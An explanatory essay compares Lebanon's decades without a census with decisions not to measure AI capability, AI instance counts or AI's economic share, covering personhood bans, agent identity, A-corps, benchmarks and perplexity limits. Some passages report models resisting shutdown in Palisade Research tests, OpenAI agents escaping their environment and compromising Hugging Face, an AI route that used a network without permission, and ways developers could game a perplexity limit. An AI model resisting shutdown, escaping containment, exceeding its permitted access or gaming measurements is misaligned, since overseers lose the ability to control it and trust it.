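# Declining to Measure AI Capability, Numbers or Economic Share to Preserve Human Arrangements

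## What it would mean to leave AI uncounted

Governments that divide power among religious or ethnic groups in set proportions sometimes avoid taking a census, because a count could show that the proportions no longer match the population. A statistics office, regulator or international body could similarly decline to keep official figures on how capable AI systems are, how many are running, or how much of an economy's output they produce. It would do this in the hope of making it easier to keep authority and resources divided as they are now.

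An *allocation* is a division of authority or resources, such as parliamentary seats, votes, tax revenue or legal powers, among parties. A *fixed share* is an allocation that does not change with the parties' relative size or strength. *Not counting* is a decision by an official body not to produce a figure it could produce.

### Lebanon since 1932

Lebanon last took a census in 1932, while France governed it under a League of Nations mandate. *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat* (Jaulin, 2009) reports the official totals, in which Christians made up 50.0% of the 793,396 residents and Muslims 48.7%. The census also registered 254,987 emigrants, nearly 85% of them Christian, and including them raised the Christian share to 58.5%. Christian leaders wanted the emigrants counted because they contributed so much to the country's wealth. Muslim leaders answered that most of the emigrants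 paid no tax.

The dispute reached a crisis in 1943, just before independence. The acting head of state, Ayoub Tabet, added a large group of emigrants to the electorate and gave Christians 32 seats in parliament to the Muslims' 22. Muslim leaders threatened to boycott the election. Egyptian and French negotiators narrowed the split to 29 and 24, and the British representative, Colonel Edward Spears, then suggested six Christian seats for every five Muslim ones until a new census could settle the question of the emigrants. Jaulin's reconstruction attributes this ratio to bargaining, whereas older accounts, such as the U.S. Library of Congress's Country Studies, trace it to the findings of the 1932 census. The ratio gave Christians 54.5% of the seats, which falls between the two Christian shares that could be drawn from that census.

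That summer Christian and Muslim leaders also reached an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. It reserved the presidency for a Maronite (a member of the country's largest Christian church), the premiership for a Sunni Muslim and the speaker's chair for a Shiite, as The Nation's *The World’s Most Dangerous Census* recounts. The new census was never taken. The six-to-five ratio lasted until the 1989 Taif agreement, which ended a civil war that had begun in 1975 and gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats, again without a census.

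A Beirut research firm estimated that the number of Christian nationals in Lebanon had grown by 174.5% since 1932 and the number of Muslims by 785.1%, according to An-Nahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019). Christians made up 33.9% of voters on the Interior Ministry's 2022 lists, but they still hold half the seats in parliament.

Leaders of several Lebanese sects later came to prefer going without a census, though they disagreed at first. A Sunni deputy introduced the bills that led to the 1932 census, hoping for a more even division of power, and in 1946 a Sunni movement asked for another, which the Maronite president kept putting off. *Does a Census in Lebanon Make Sense?* (Weeks, 2016) quotes the analyst Randa Slim on where each group stood by 2016: the Christians had half of parliament, the Sunnis had the premiership, and the Shiite party Hezbollah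 was busy fighting in Syria. A census would also have set Sunnis against Shiites, as well as Muslims against Christians, because the two Muslim groups each make up about 30% of voters and a precise figure would give one a claim against the other. *Is Hezbollah sending a message with 'only 15 percent Christians' in Lebanon* (L'Orient Today, 2024) reported that both Sunnis and Christians rejected the idea of splitting power equally among the three groups.

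The Lebanese case combines an allocation that people justify by a count, a population that has since changed, and an official decision not to count again. The arrangement does not depend on ignorance of the change. "Everybody knows that the Muslim population is greater," the political scientist Rania Maktabi told The Nation. But Lebanon has no official number that a party could cite as grounds for a new allocation.

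Without an official count, politicians and newspapers use rough estimates. In 2023 Lebanon's caretaker prime minister cited a report that put Christians at 19.4% of the population, but would not say who wrote it. In 2024 a pro-Hezbollah newspaper arrived at 15.7% by guessing the religion of school-leaving exam candidates from their names. That method relies on a *proxy*, a quantity easier to observe than the one it estimates, and Christian politicians easily attacked it.

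### Three things one could count

For AI, the missing figure could be any of three.

*AI capability* is what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or by its performance on real work. Decisions already depend on it. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an approach to oversight in which benchmarks assess what a model can do and evaluators certify its safety and legal compliance before anyone deploys it. This approach allocates legal powers, such as which systems may act in medicine or finance and how much they may do without a person's approval.

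An *AI instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own task and working memory. The number of instances can jump within seconds. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to work on the problem when its owner agrees to a faster internet connection. They ask whether the owner is now dealing with one agent or eighteen. There are eighteen instances, but a law that hands something out per head would still have to define a head.

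Votes are the clearest example of such an allocation. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term *digital minds* for AI systems and emulated brains (software simulations of a brain) that might have interests or claims of their own. They observe that if such minds had political equality and came to outnumber people, democratic principles would entitle them to political control.

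The *AI share of production* is the part of an economy's output that AI systems produce, which is different from the size of the AI industry. If an insurer uses an AI system to settle claims, the fee it pays for the system is revenue of the AI industry, but the settled claims are AI-produced output that the national accounts record under insurance. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate total AI production in the United States by adding up the running of models for users and the research and training behind them. Their estimate measures the industry but reveals little about how much of the insurer's work AI now does. A legislature could make the allocation of tax revenue depend on the AI share, for instance by paying every citizen a dividend that rises with it.

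AI's capability, numbers and economic share can change separately. A company can double the number of instances it runs without making the model more capable, and a better model may need fewer copies for the same work. An institution could therefore publish one figure and decline to produce another.

All three can also change much faster than a population. The Beirut firm estimated that Lebanon's Muslim population grew by 785% over 87 years. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by more than 2,000% per year in both 2024 and 2025. Output and population are not strictly comparable, but a fixed share that took decades to look out of date in Lebanon could look out of date for AI within a year or two.

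### Four policies that look alike

An official body may publish no figure for any of several reasons, and a body that does publish one can still leave a fixed share unchanged.

A government that has no means to measure something has not yet decided to leave it uncounted. Lebanon could not have held a census during most of its civil war, whatever its leaders wanted. AI's share of production is largely unmeasurable now. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) attributes this to national accounts, which fold AI into wider categories such as software, semiconductors and IT services, and statisticians often cannot tell which services use AI. Brookings points out that much AI use is also free or bundled into products at an unchanged price, so no transaction records it.

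Here, *not counting* means declining to measure something that could be measured. Peacetime Lebanon has the means to count. It took a census of buildings in 2004, and in 2017 its statistics office helped to count 174,422 Palestinian refugees, as MEMRI, a media-monitoring institute, reported. Yet when a journalist asked the same office about citizens' religion, an official replied, "We are not allowed to do this kind of counting," according to L'Orient Today's *Mikati says 'Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population'*. The refusal can be narrow. After the 1950s, the government kept publishing estimates of the total population but left out the breakdown by sect. An AI agency could do much the same by reporting what companies spend on data centres without ever asking how many AI instances run in them.

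More money and effort would let a government measure things about AI that it can't measure now, so the line between inability and refusal can move. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments lacked detailed information about AI and should invest in measuring its capabilities and effects. A government that rejects such advice because the staff would cost too much is still unable to count rather than refusing to. If it rejects the advice because the figures would unsettle an existing division of power, it is refusing to count, though at an earlier stage than Lebanon did.

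Measuring in secret leaves the public record empty but gives some people the figures. The historian Alexandre Abi Younes told L'Orient Today that Lebanon held unofficial censuses in 1943 and 1951, and that two presidents used the results to plan rural development and kept them out of politics. The head of a private Beirut firm told The Nation that he had a complete count of Lebanese citizens, down to each building, and would not share it. AI is easier to count in secret than a population, because a company that runs a model on its own servers has to allot chips to each copy and so can hardly avoid knowing roughly how many there are. If a regulator collected those totals in confidence and published nothing, outsiders would know no more than if nobody had counted, but the company and the regulator would have *private information*, which one party to a bargain knows and the other does not.

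Finally, a government can measure something, publish the result and change nothing. Lebanon partly does this. Its voter lists show the Christian share at about a third, though they have many errors, such as including dead people and recording emigrants as still living in Lebanon. The figure doesn't affect how seats are allocated. Marc Farra, a programmer who helped to turn earlier lists into a public map, told The Nation he doubted that having such numbers drove policy at all. The AI equivalent would be a published capability score with no rule attached to it. A fixed share can therefore survive open counting, at least for a while, and anyone who defends not counting has to explain what it protects that publishing a figure and ignoring it would not.

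### Who the parties are

Every large group in Lebanon whose numbers were in dispute had leaders who bargained for it. AI systems have no such leaders, because they hold no recognised share of anything. Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities, and that the law's task is to divide rights and duties among human beings.

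For now, the growth of AI strengthens the companies and states that own the systems. More or better instances give the owner more output and bargaining power, which weakens workers, competitors or other states. An agency that declined to publish the AI share of production would therefore mainly help the owners, even if it meant to protect human arrangements from machines. A legislature would find the owners' gains harder to see and to tax.

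AI systems might themselves be a party to a later settlement. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, arguing that these rights would reduce the risk of catastrophe for people. With Arbel, they propose a halfway form, the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run, which holds property in its own name. Their argument for the A-corp is practical and does not require that AI systems be conscious. Shulman and Bostrom start from a moral concern, that digital minds' interests might count as much as a human's or more. They look for an arrangement under which neither side could trample the other, even after digital minds outnumbered and outpaced people. A fixed share for humans would have to protect both sides in this way.

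The comparison with Lebanon is weakest here. Lebanese leaders on both sides helped prevent a census, and each side could guess at the numbers. With AI, human institutions alone would decide not to count, and the AI systems, or the firms that run them, might have more accurate figures than those institutions.

### Whether anyone proposes it

A brief search found no author who recommends leaving AI uncounted to keep shares as they are, though someone may have done so in a less visible source. Most of the published advice favors counting AI. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) urges statistics agencies to start separate accounts for AI now. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a jurisdiction which registers AI agents and data enlarges its tax base and its national accounts. Even Gasser and colleagues, who think that AI companies and their models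 distort the tests by adapting to them, want closer scrutiny of how AI is measured and do not ask anyone to stop measuring it.

The closest thing to a case against measurement is a blog post, *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), by someone who once wrote a task for the test suite of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's best-known chart tracks how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. The post argues that this chart has served AI companies and investors better than the public, and it cites a venture capital firm that presented the trend as the one to bet on. Its evidence is a handful of prominent articles, which the author admits is not a full survey, and it grants that governments may also have learned something useful from the chart. The Lebanese feared that a number would upset a balance that suited them, whereas the post's author thinks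 the balance is already tipping towards the industry and that the number helps it along. The post is also aimed at independent researchers, whose silence would not be an official decision.

An argument for or against counting AI therefore has to draw on work done for other purposes: statistical studies of when governments take censuses, the bargaining model that political scientists use to explain why wars start, and the philosophy of digital minds.

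## The number of AI systems, and the votes and payments that could depend on it

### What copying does to equal shares

No AI system has a vote today. If a society ever decided that some of them deserved a vote or a basic income, it would need to know how many there were. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a given cause, a society that gives them votes must either modify one person, one vote or regulate their production.

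For example, suppose a small town has 100 human voters, of whom 40 want a new tax and 60 oppose it. The town divides $100,000 a month equally among its residents. A digital mind that favours the tax moves in, with the same rights as everyone else. It then copies itself, and the copies all agree with it.

| Digital minds | Votes for the tax | Votes against | Digital share of the electorate | Monthly payment per resident |
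|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 60 | 1% | $990 |
| 16 | 56 | 60 | 14% | $862 |
| 32 | 72 | 60 | 24% | $758 |
| 128 | 168 | 60 | 56% | $439 |
| 1,024 | 1,064 | 60 | 91% | $89 |

The tax passes once there are 21 digital minds, long before they are a majority and without any human changing their vote. If their number doubles every day, they reach 21 on the fifth day. A human family would need eighteen years to raise each new voter, who might not vote as the parents do. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that a single company could also concentrate political power in itself by creating very large numbers of digital voters.

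The payment also fails, but more slowly. To keep giving everyone $1,000, the town would need $1,124,000 a month by the tenth day. Shulman and Bostrom expect that taxing the copies' earnings would help little. If anyone may make copies, people will keep making them until a copy earns only what it costs to run, which leaves almost nothing to tax. This conclusion assumes free competition in copying, so a limit on copies would weaken it.

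Dividing the money by need instead of equally would be worse for the humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much digital life as human life, so a fund that aimed to do the most good would go to the digital minds.

They look for remedies by asking what people would accept if humans could multiply this way. They suggest that societies would soon restrict reproduction if anyone could pour garden debris into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, because a few people could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond covering each child's needs, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, the person who made the copies might have to share one vote with them.

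Each remedy requires different information. Under vote-sharing, the town's 1,024 digital minds would share one vote, and the tax would fail by 60 to 41. The town would need a record of which mind came from which, but not a total. A permit system would need a total and a way to find unlicensed copies. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to be able to monitor privately owned computers, and suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then discard its memory of everything else. A guaranteed minimum share for humans would not require a count.

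Anyone who thinks AI systems are only tools can reject the argument at its first step, because a tool has no claim to a vote. Even then, copies of an AI system can crowd people out wherever an institution hears everyone who turns up. California already has a law addressing a version of this problem, described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which requires public comments at local government meetings to come from real people and not from AI bots. A clerk can apply this rule without knowing how many bots there are, but has to know whether a speaker is human.

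### How many agents are in the house?

An institution that wanted to count AI systems would first have to decide what to count. Arbel and colleagues encountered this problem when studying liability, because a court that wants to hold someone responsible for harm has to know which AI caused it. They distinguish *thin identity*, which connects each thing an AI does to a human who made it or set it to work, from *thick identity*, which sorts AI systems into separate agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved.

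Their household story, set in 2030, involves several AI systems besides an assistant and its seventeen copies. The assistant is a future version of Anthropic's Claude. Its copies consult a service that runs on OpenAI's GPT-7, while a cluster of small agents from the Chinese model family Qwen probes the router. Amazon's Alexa coordinates the work, and an AI mapping service called MeshBoost supplies data. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. The logs show that a Claude agent approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running that agent.

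Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. The answer depends on the rule.

| What to count | Total | Where the total would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| People and firms that set the AIs to work | 2 or more | Lawsuits against humans |
| Models | 5, or 4 if Alexa runs on a version of Claude | Safety tests before release |
| Instances | At least 25 | Estimates of computing use |
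| Agents with separate goals | Anywhere from 1 to 25 or more | Penalties for the AIs themselves |
| Instances still running when the FBI arrives | Unknown, but no Qwen agents | A census on a fixed date |

The figure of 25 consists of the eighteen Claudes, Alexa, and at least two agents each from GPT-7, Qwen and MeshBoost. The unclaimed Claude may be one of the eighteen or a nineteenth.

The number of agents with separate goals is the hardest to settle, because it depends on the copies' goals. Arbel and colleagues compare the copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

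Arbel and colleagues cite experiments that offer a little evidence on whether copies of an AI are separate agents. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models that a computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down. Models that already resisted being shut down then resisted more. Perhaps they treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, in which case counting instances would overstate the number of separate agents. This is weak evidence, since small changes in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

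Agents also change while they run. A company may update an agent's underlying model, rewrite its instructions and add to its memory until nothing of the original remains, and there is no agreed rule for when one agent has ended and another has begun. Researchers also have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, because they can't read them directly from the billions of numbers that make up a model, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

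Nobody yet knows how to count AI agents with separate goals, so a statistics office that publishes no figure for them is not refusing to count. The office could count instances if it obtained the records of the companies that run them.

Owners would also create more agents if each one brought a vote or a payment, and hide some or present several as one if each brought a tax or a legal risk. Arbel and colleagues expect people to obscure who is behind an AI as businesses do with layers of subsidiaries, but far more cheaply, since starting another instance is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity.

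### Registering companies instead of copies

Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI, to avoid these puzzles. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of owner would take effect only once they had recorded it publicly. Each A-corp would have a unique identifier and a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then give other AIs limited permission to act. A contract would bind the company only if it carried the certificate, so a court could establish who had made the contract without asking how many AI copies had worked on it.

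This solves the problem of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on badly managed A-corps failing. An AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its AI manager would therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Managers that chose badly would lose the company's assets, and their companies would fail. In the long run, the surviving A-corps would each behave like a single agent with consistent goals. This is a prediction about a legal form that does not exist yet, and a badly run A-corp could do a lot of damage before it ran out of money.

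A register of A-corps would give a steadier total than a count of instances, since a company would stay on it while thousands of copies came and went. But one A-corp might run ten instances and another ten million. If allocations were made per A-corp, an owner could also get a larger share by registering a hundred companies, just as they could by making copies if allocations were made per instance. Some owners would also stay off the register if they could. Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary adoption would not be enough and want the law to require it, with enforcement at points that AI businesses cannot easily avoid, such as access to American markets and to computing power.

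### Work that a headcount misses

Even an accurate count of every running instance would miss most of the work that short-lived ones do. For example, a company might use 10,000 AI agents to solve a hard mathematical problem in 88 hours.

If all the agents run the whole time, they work 880,000 agent-hours. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to match that. A census would count all 10,000 agents during the run and none a week after it ended. About 100 agents running continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours each, would work the same total number of hours.

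A population census can count people on a single date because few people are born and die in the same week. For AI, total agent-hours over a month or a year would be more informative than a single-date count and harder to manipulate. An owner who knew the census date could switch off most of the copies the night before.

Agent-hours are also a flawed measure, because agents run at different speeds. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains, given enough hardware, so one might experience thousands of years in a calendar year. They argue that the benefit such a mind gets from a longer life should be measured by the time it experiences. A monthly income based on calendar time would then seem very small to that mind, while its human neighbours would find an income based on experienced time enormous. A government would have to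 choose between the two before it could use any count to work out what to pay.

### Who has figures now

The companies that run AI models have the best information about how many instances exist. Outsiders can learn much less from the public statements that Arbel and colleagues cite. The makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 advertise that it can direct a maximum of 100 sub-agents on one task. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that there would be billions of agents.

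Regulation often addresses AI models rather than their copies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, requires developers to assess the risk that a model will escape their control. As Arbel and colleagues note, the law does not specify how to attribute an escape when millions of copies of one model are running.

Identifiers for individual agents could eventually produce better counts. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed one scheme, and Arbel and colleagues regard such proposals as a start on thin identity. An identifier could connect an agent to a responsible person, much as banks must connect an account to a customer. Any count would be a by-product and would include only agents that dealt with someone who asked to see their identifiers, so it could miss ten thousand agents working on a proof inside one company.

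If officials collected no data, outsiders could still estimate the number of AI instances from chips or electricity. Suppose an analyst learns that a data centre draws 100 megawatts, and guesses that half of it powers chips that run AI models, at 1 kilowatt per chip. That makes 50,000 chips. If each chip can run between 2 and 20 instances at once, the data centre could run between 100,000 and a million. These figures are illustrative, but even with an accurate electricity figure, the analyst would have to guess the number of instances per chip, because it depends on the model and software, which only the company knows.

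That number also changes. If engineers fitted twice as many instances on each chip, the true total could double while the electricity bill stayed the same. A single conversation can move between many chips, sometimes in data centres on different continents, so an estimate for one country may include work done for another.

Outsiders could probably still notice a hundredfold rise, but they could not enforce a permit system or predict the winner of an election as close as the one in the imaginary town, where 21 copies were enough to decide the result. In a public argument, each side would choose the end of the range that suited it, as Lebanese politicians already do with voter lists and exam candidates. The companies would know which side was closer to the true number.

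### Laws that make the count irrelevant

A legislature can keep votes and payments with humans by ruling that AI systems may not receive them. It then has no need to avoid counting AI systems, because their number does not affect anyone's legal share. Idaho (in 2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed laws of this kind, which deny AI *legal personhood*, the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Legislators have introduced related bills in twelve states since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, reports that many of them share almost the same wording and have met virtually no organised opposition.

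Idaho's law denies personhood to AI, environmental entities, animals and inanimate objects. According to AI Frontiers, AI was almost an afterthought in the early bills, whose supporters were mainly worried about environmentalism and animal rights. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. The bill's definition of a governmental entity, reproduced in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, includes the courts, local legislative bodies and the state legislature. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that North Dakota has a similar ban.

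Tennessee's legislators changed the definition of "person" throughout the state's code to exclude artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any kind of machine, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The change became law on April 28, 2026, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending two months later. Its sponsors were openly worried about authority passing to machines. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robots that companies had appointed as chief executives, and candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office.

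Other states have come close or are still trying. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, The Regulatory Review reports, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) records no progress after April 21. By June the sponsor, Cody Maynard, was considering which of his AI proposals to reintroduce, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September. Ohio's bill would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities", a phrase quoted in the commentary *Ohio House Bill 469*. But in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected no AI regulation to pass there by the December deadline.

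These laws have changed little so far, because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

Personhood bans fix a group's share more directly than Lebanon's lack of a new census does. Christians and Muslims in Lebanon agree that both communities are entitled to seats but disagree about how many, so a new count would give one side an argument for more. A personhood ban removes the entitlement, so publishing or leaking the number of AI instances in Utah would not change any votes or payments.

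The ban depends instead on a judgement about what AI systems are. If good evidence appeared that some digital minds had experiences and interests like a person's, their number would matter a great deal. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over such minds would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think a compromise that protected human property and privileges could be defensible, particularly if the digital minds supported it.

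A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and no state can bind Congress, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it argues that each of these laws closes the question of personhood permanently. Protecting human votes also doesn't require a ban this broad. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes that corporations, as legal persons, can own property and sign contracts but cannot vote, and AI Frontiers suggests that a legislature could ban AI voting alone.

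In another respect, the bans may be too narrow. According to AI Frontiers, they do not address whether a corporation's managers must be persons. Someone might create something close to an A-corp by setting up an ordinary company and letting AI agents run it. Such companies could buy property, hire lobbyists and grow, even though the AI systems running them had no votes or legal rights. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would bar AI from holding corporate office, but none had become law by September 2026. Where AI may run companies, a state that had stopped counting AI systems would find it harder to notice how much control had already passed to them.

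## AI capability, and the rules that a measurement sets off

A legislature that denies AI systems votes and property can ignore how many of them there are more easily than what they can do, because a system that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be dangerous whatever its legal status. Governments and AI companies have written rules that apply once a measurement reaches a stated level. Someone could keep such a rule from applying, without repealing it, by stopping the measurement or by continuing to measure something that no longer matters.

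### Exams and task lengths

The simplest way to measure AI capability is to give a model a fixed list of questions and count the right answers. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, came out in 2020. The best model at the time, GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, but the next two years added less than four points, with 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 a year later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the result. A statistics office that had adopted MMLU in 2020 and kept using it would now be reporting that AI had almost stopped improving.

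Combining many tests into one score avoids some of this trouble. The research group Epoch AI does this by statistically estimating the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare a model that took only hard tests with one that took only easy ones. Epoch's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of 2025 with about 154. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that.

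METR measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it paid professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long they took. It runs each AI agent six times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work, so this result does not mean that GPT-5 could do half of everything a professional does in two hours.

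These tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Six months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. A regulator could not use METR's suite to enforce a rule that took effect at a 40-hour horizon, because the suite could not reliably distinguish a 20-hour model from a 40-hour one.

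### Perplexity

Developers can also measure a language model's capability without exam questions. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the right next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

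"Typically" here means the geometric mean. Suppose the model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1. Real models predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *pretraining loss*. A perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39.

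In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so progress should be tracked by improvements in prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

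The figures come from a narrow test. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), they measure how well models predict computer code held back from training. OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount.

They also miss most of what happened between 2023 and 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. The two models scored 126 and 152 on Epoch's index. OpenAI made nearly all of that gain after pretraining, much of it through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward successful attempts. An office that tracked only perplexity would have recorded little progress until GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

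### What a result can require

A *threshold rule* takes effect when a measured quantity passes a set level. The best-known legal thresholds use *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe.

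These company frameworks use capability thresholds instead of compute thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without.

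Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed alone and 25 of 50 succeed with the model, and the company has promised new safeguards if the gain exceeds 20 percentage points. The gain is 30 points, so the company must add the safeguards or withhold the model. If nobody had run the trial, the company could have released the model without the new safeguards.

Medicines regulators use the opposite default and keep a drug off the market until its maker has provided evidence that it is safe. If AI rules worked this way, a company that skipped the trial could not release the model. Anyone who hopes to protect human authority by leaving AI capability unmeasured therefore has to check what the existing rules require when there is no result, because if they require nothing, the developer can carry on.

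An incident can also halt AI development without a capability test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its most advanced development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after another escape. Such incidents are hard to avoid recording, but they reveal a capability only after something has gone wrong.

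### The proposal to limit perplexity

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea and proposed limits on how far *superintelligence* (AI that greatly surpasses people) may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Capping AI's growth in this way requires measuring it, and declining to measure it would let the growth continue unrecorded.

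Altman and Brockman want every laboratory to share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism would be unfair if the laboratories later agreed on figures, but there is no threshold until they do.

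Perplexity is an odd measure to use for a limit relative to people, because it compares models' predictions with each other and no score corresponds to human ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki conceded in the original post: scores are hard to compare between companies, they do not indicate any particular danger, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Loss has a minimum because part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and near that minimum a small fall in loss might represent a large gain in ability.

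Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good but would prefer other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could cheat. They observe that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give each of those tokens a probability of two in a billion. This adds about 0.1 to the loss, so a model that would otherwise score 0.70 scores 0.80 and is hardly less useful. An inspector would catch a trick this crude, though perhaps not a subtler one. Even so, Larsen and colleagues consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it at least involves a definite number.

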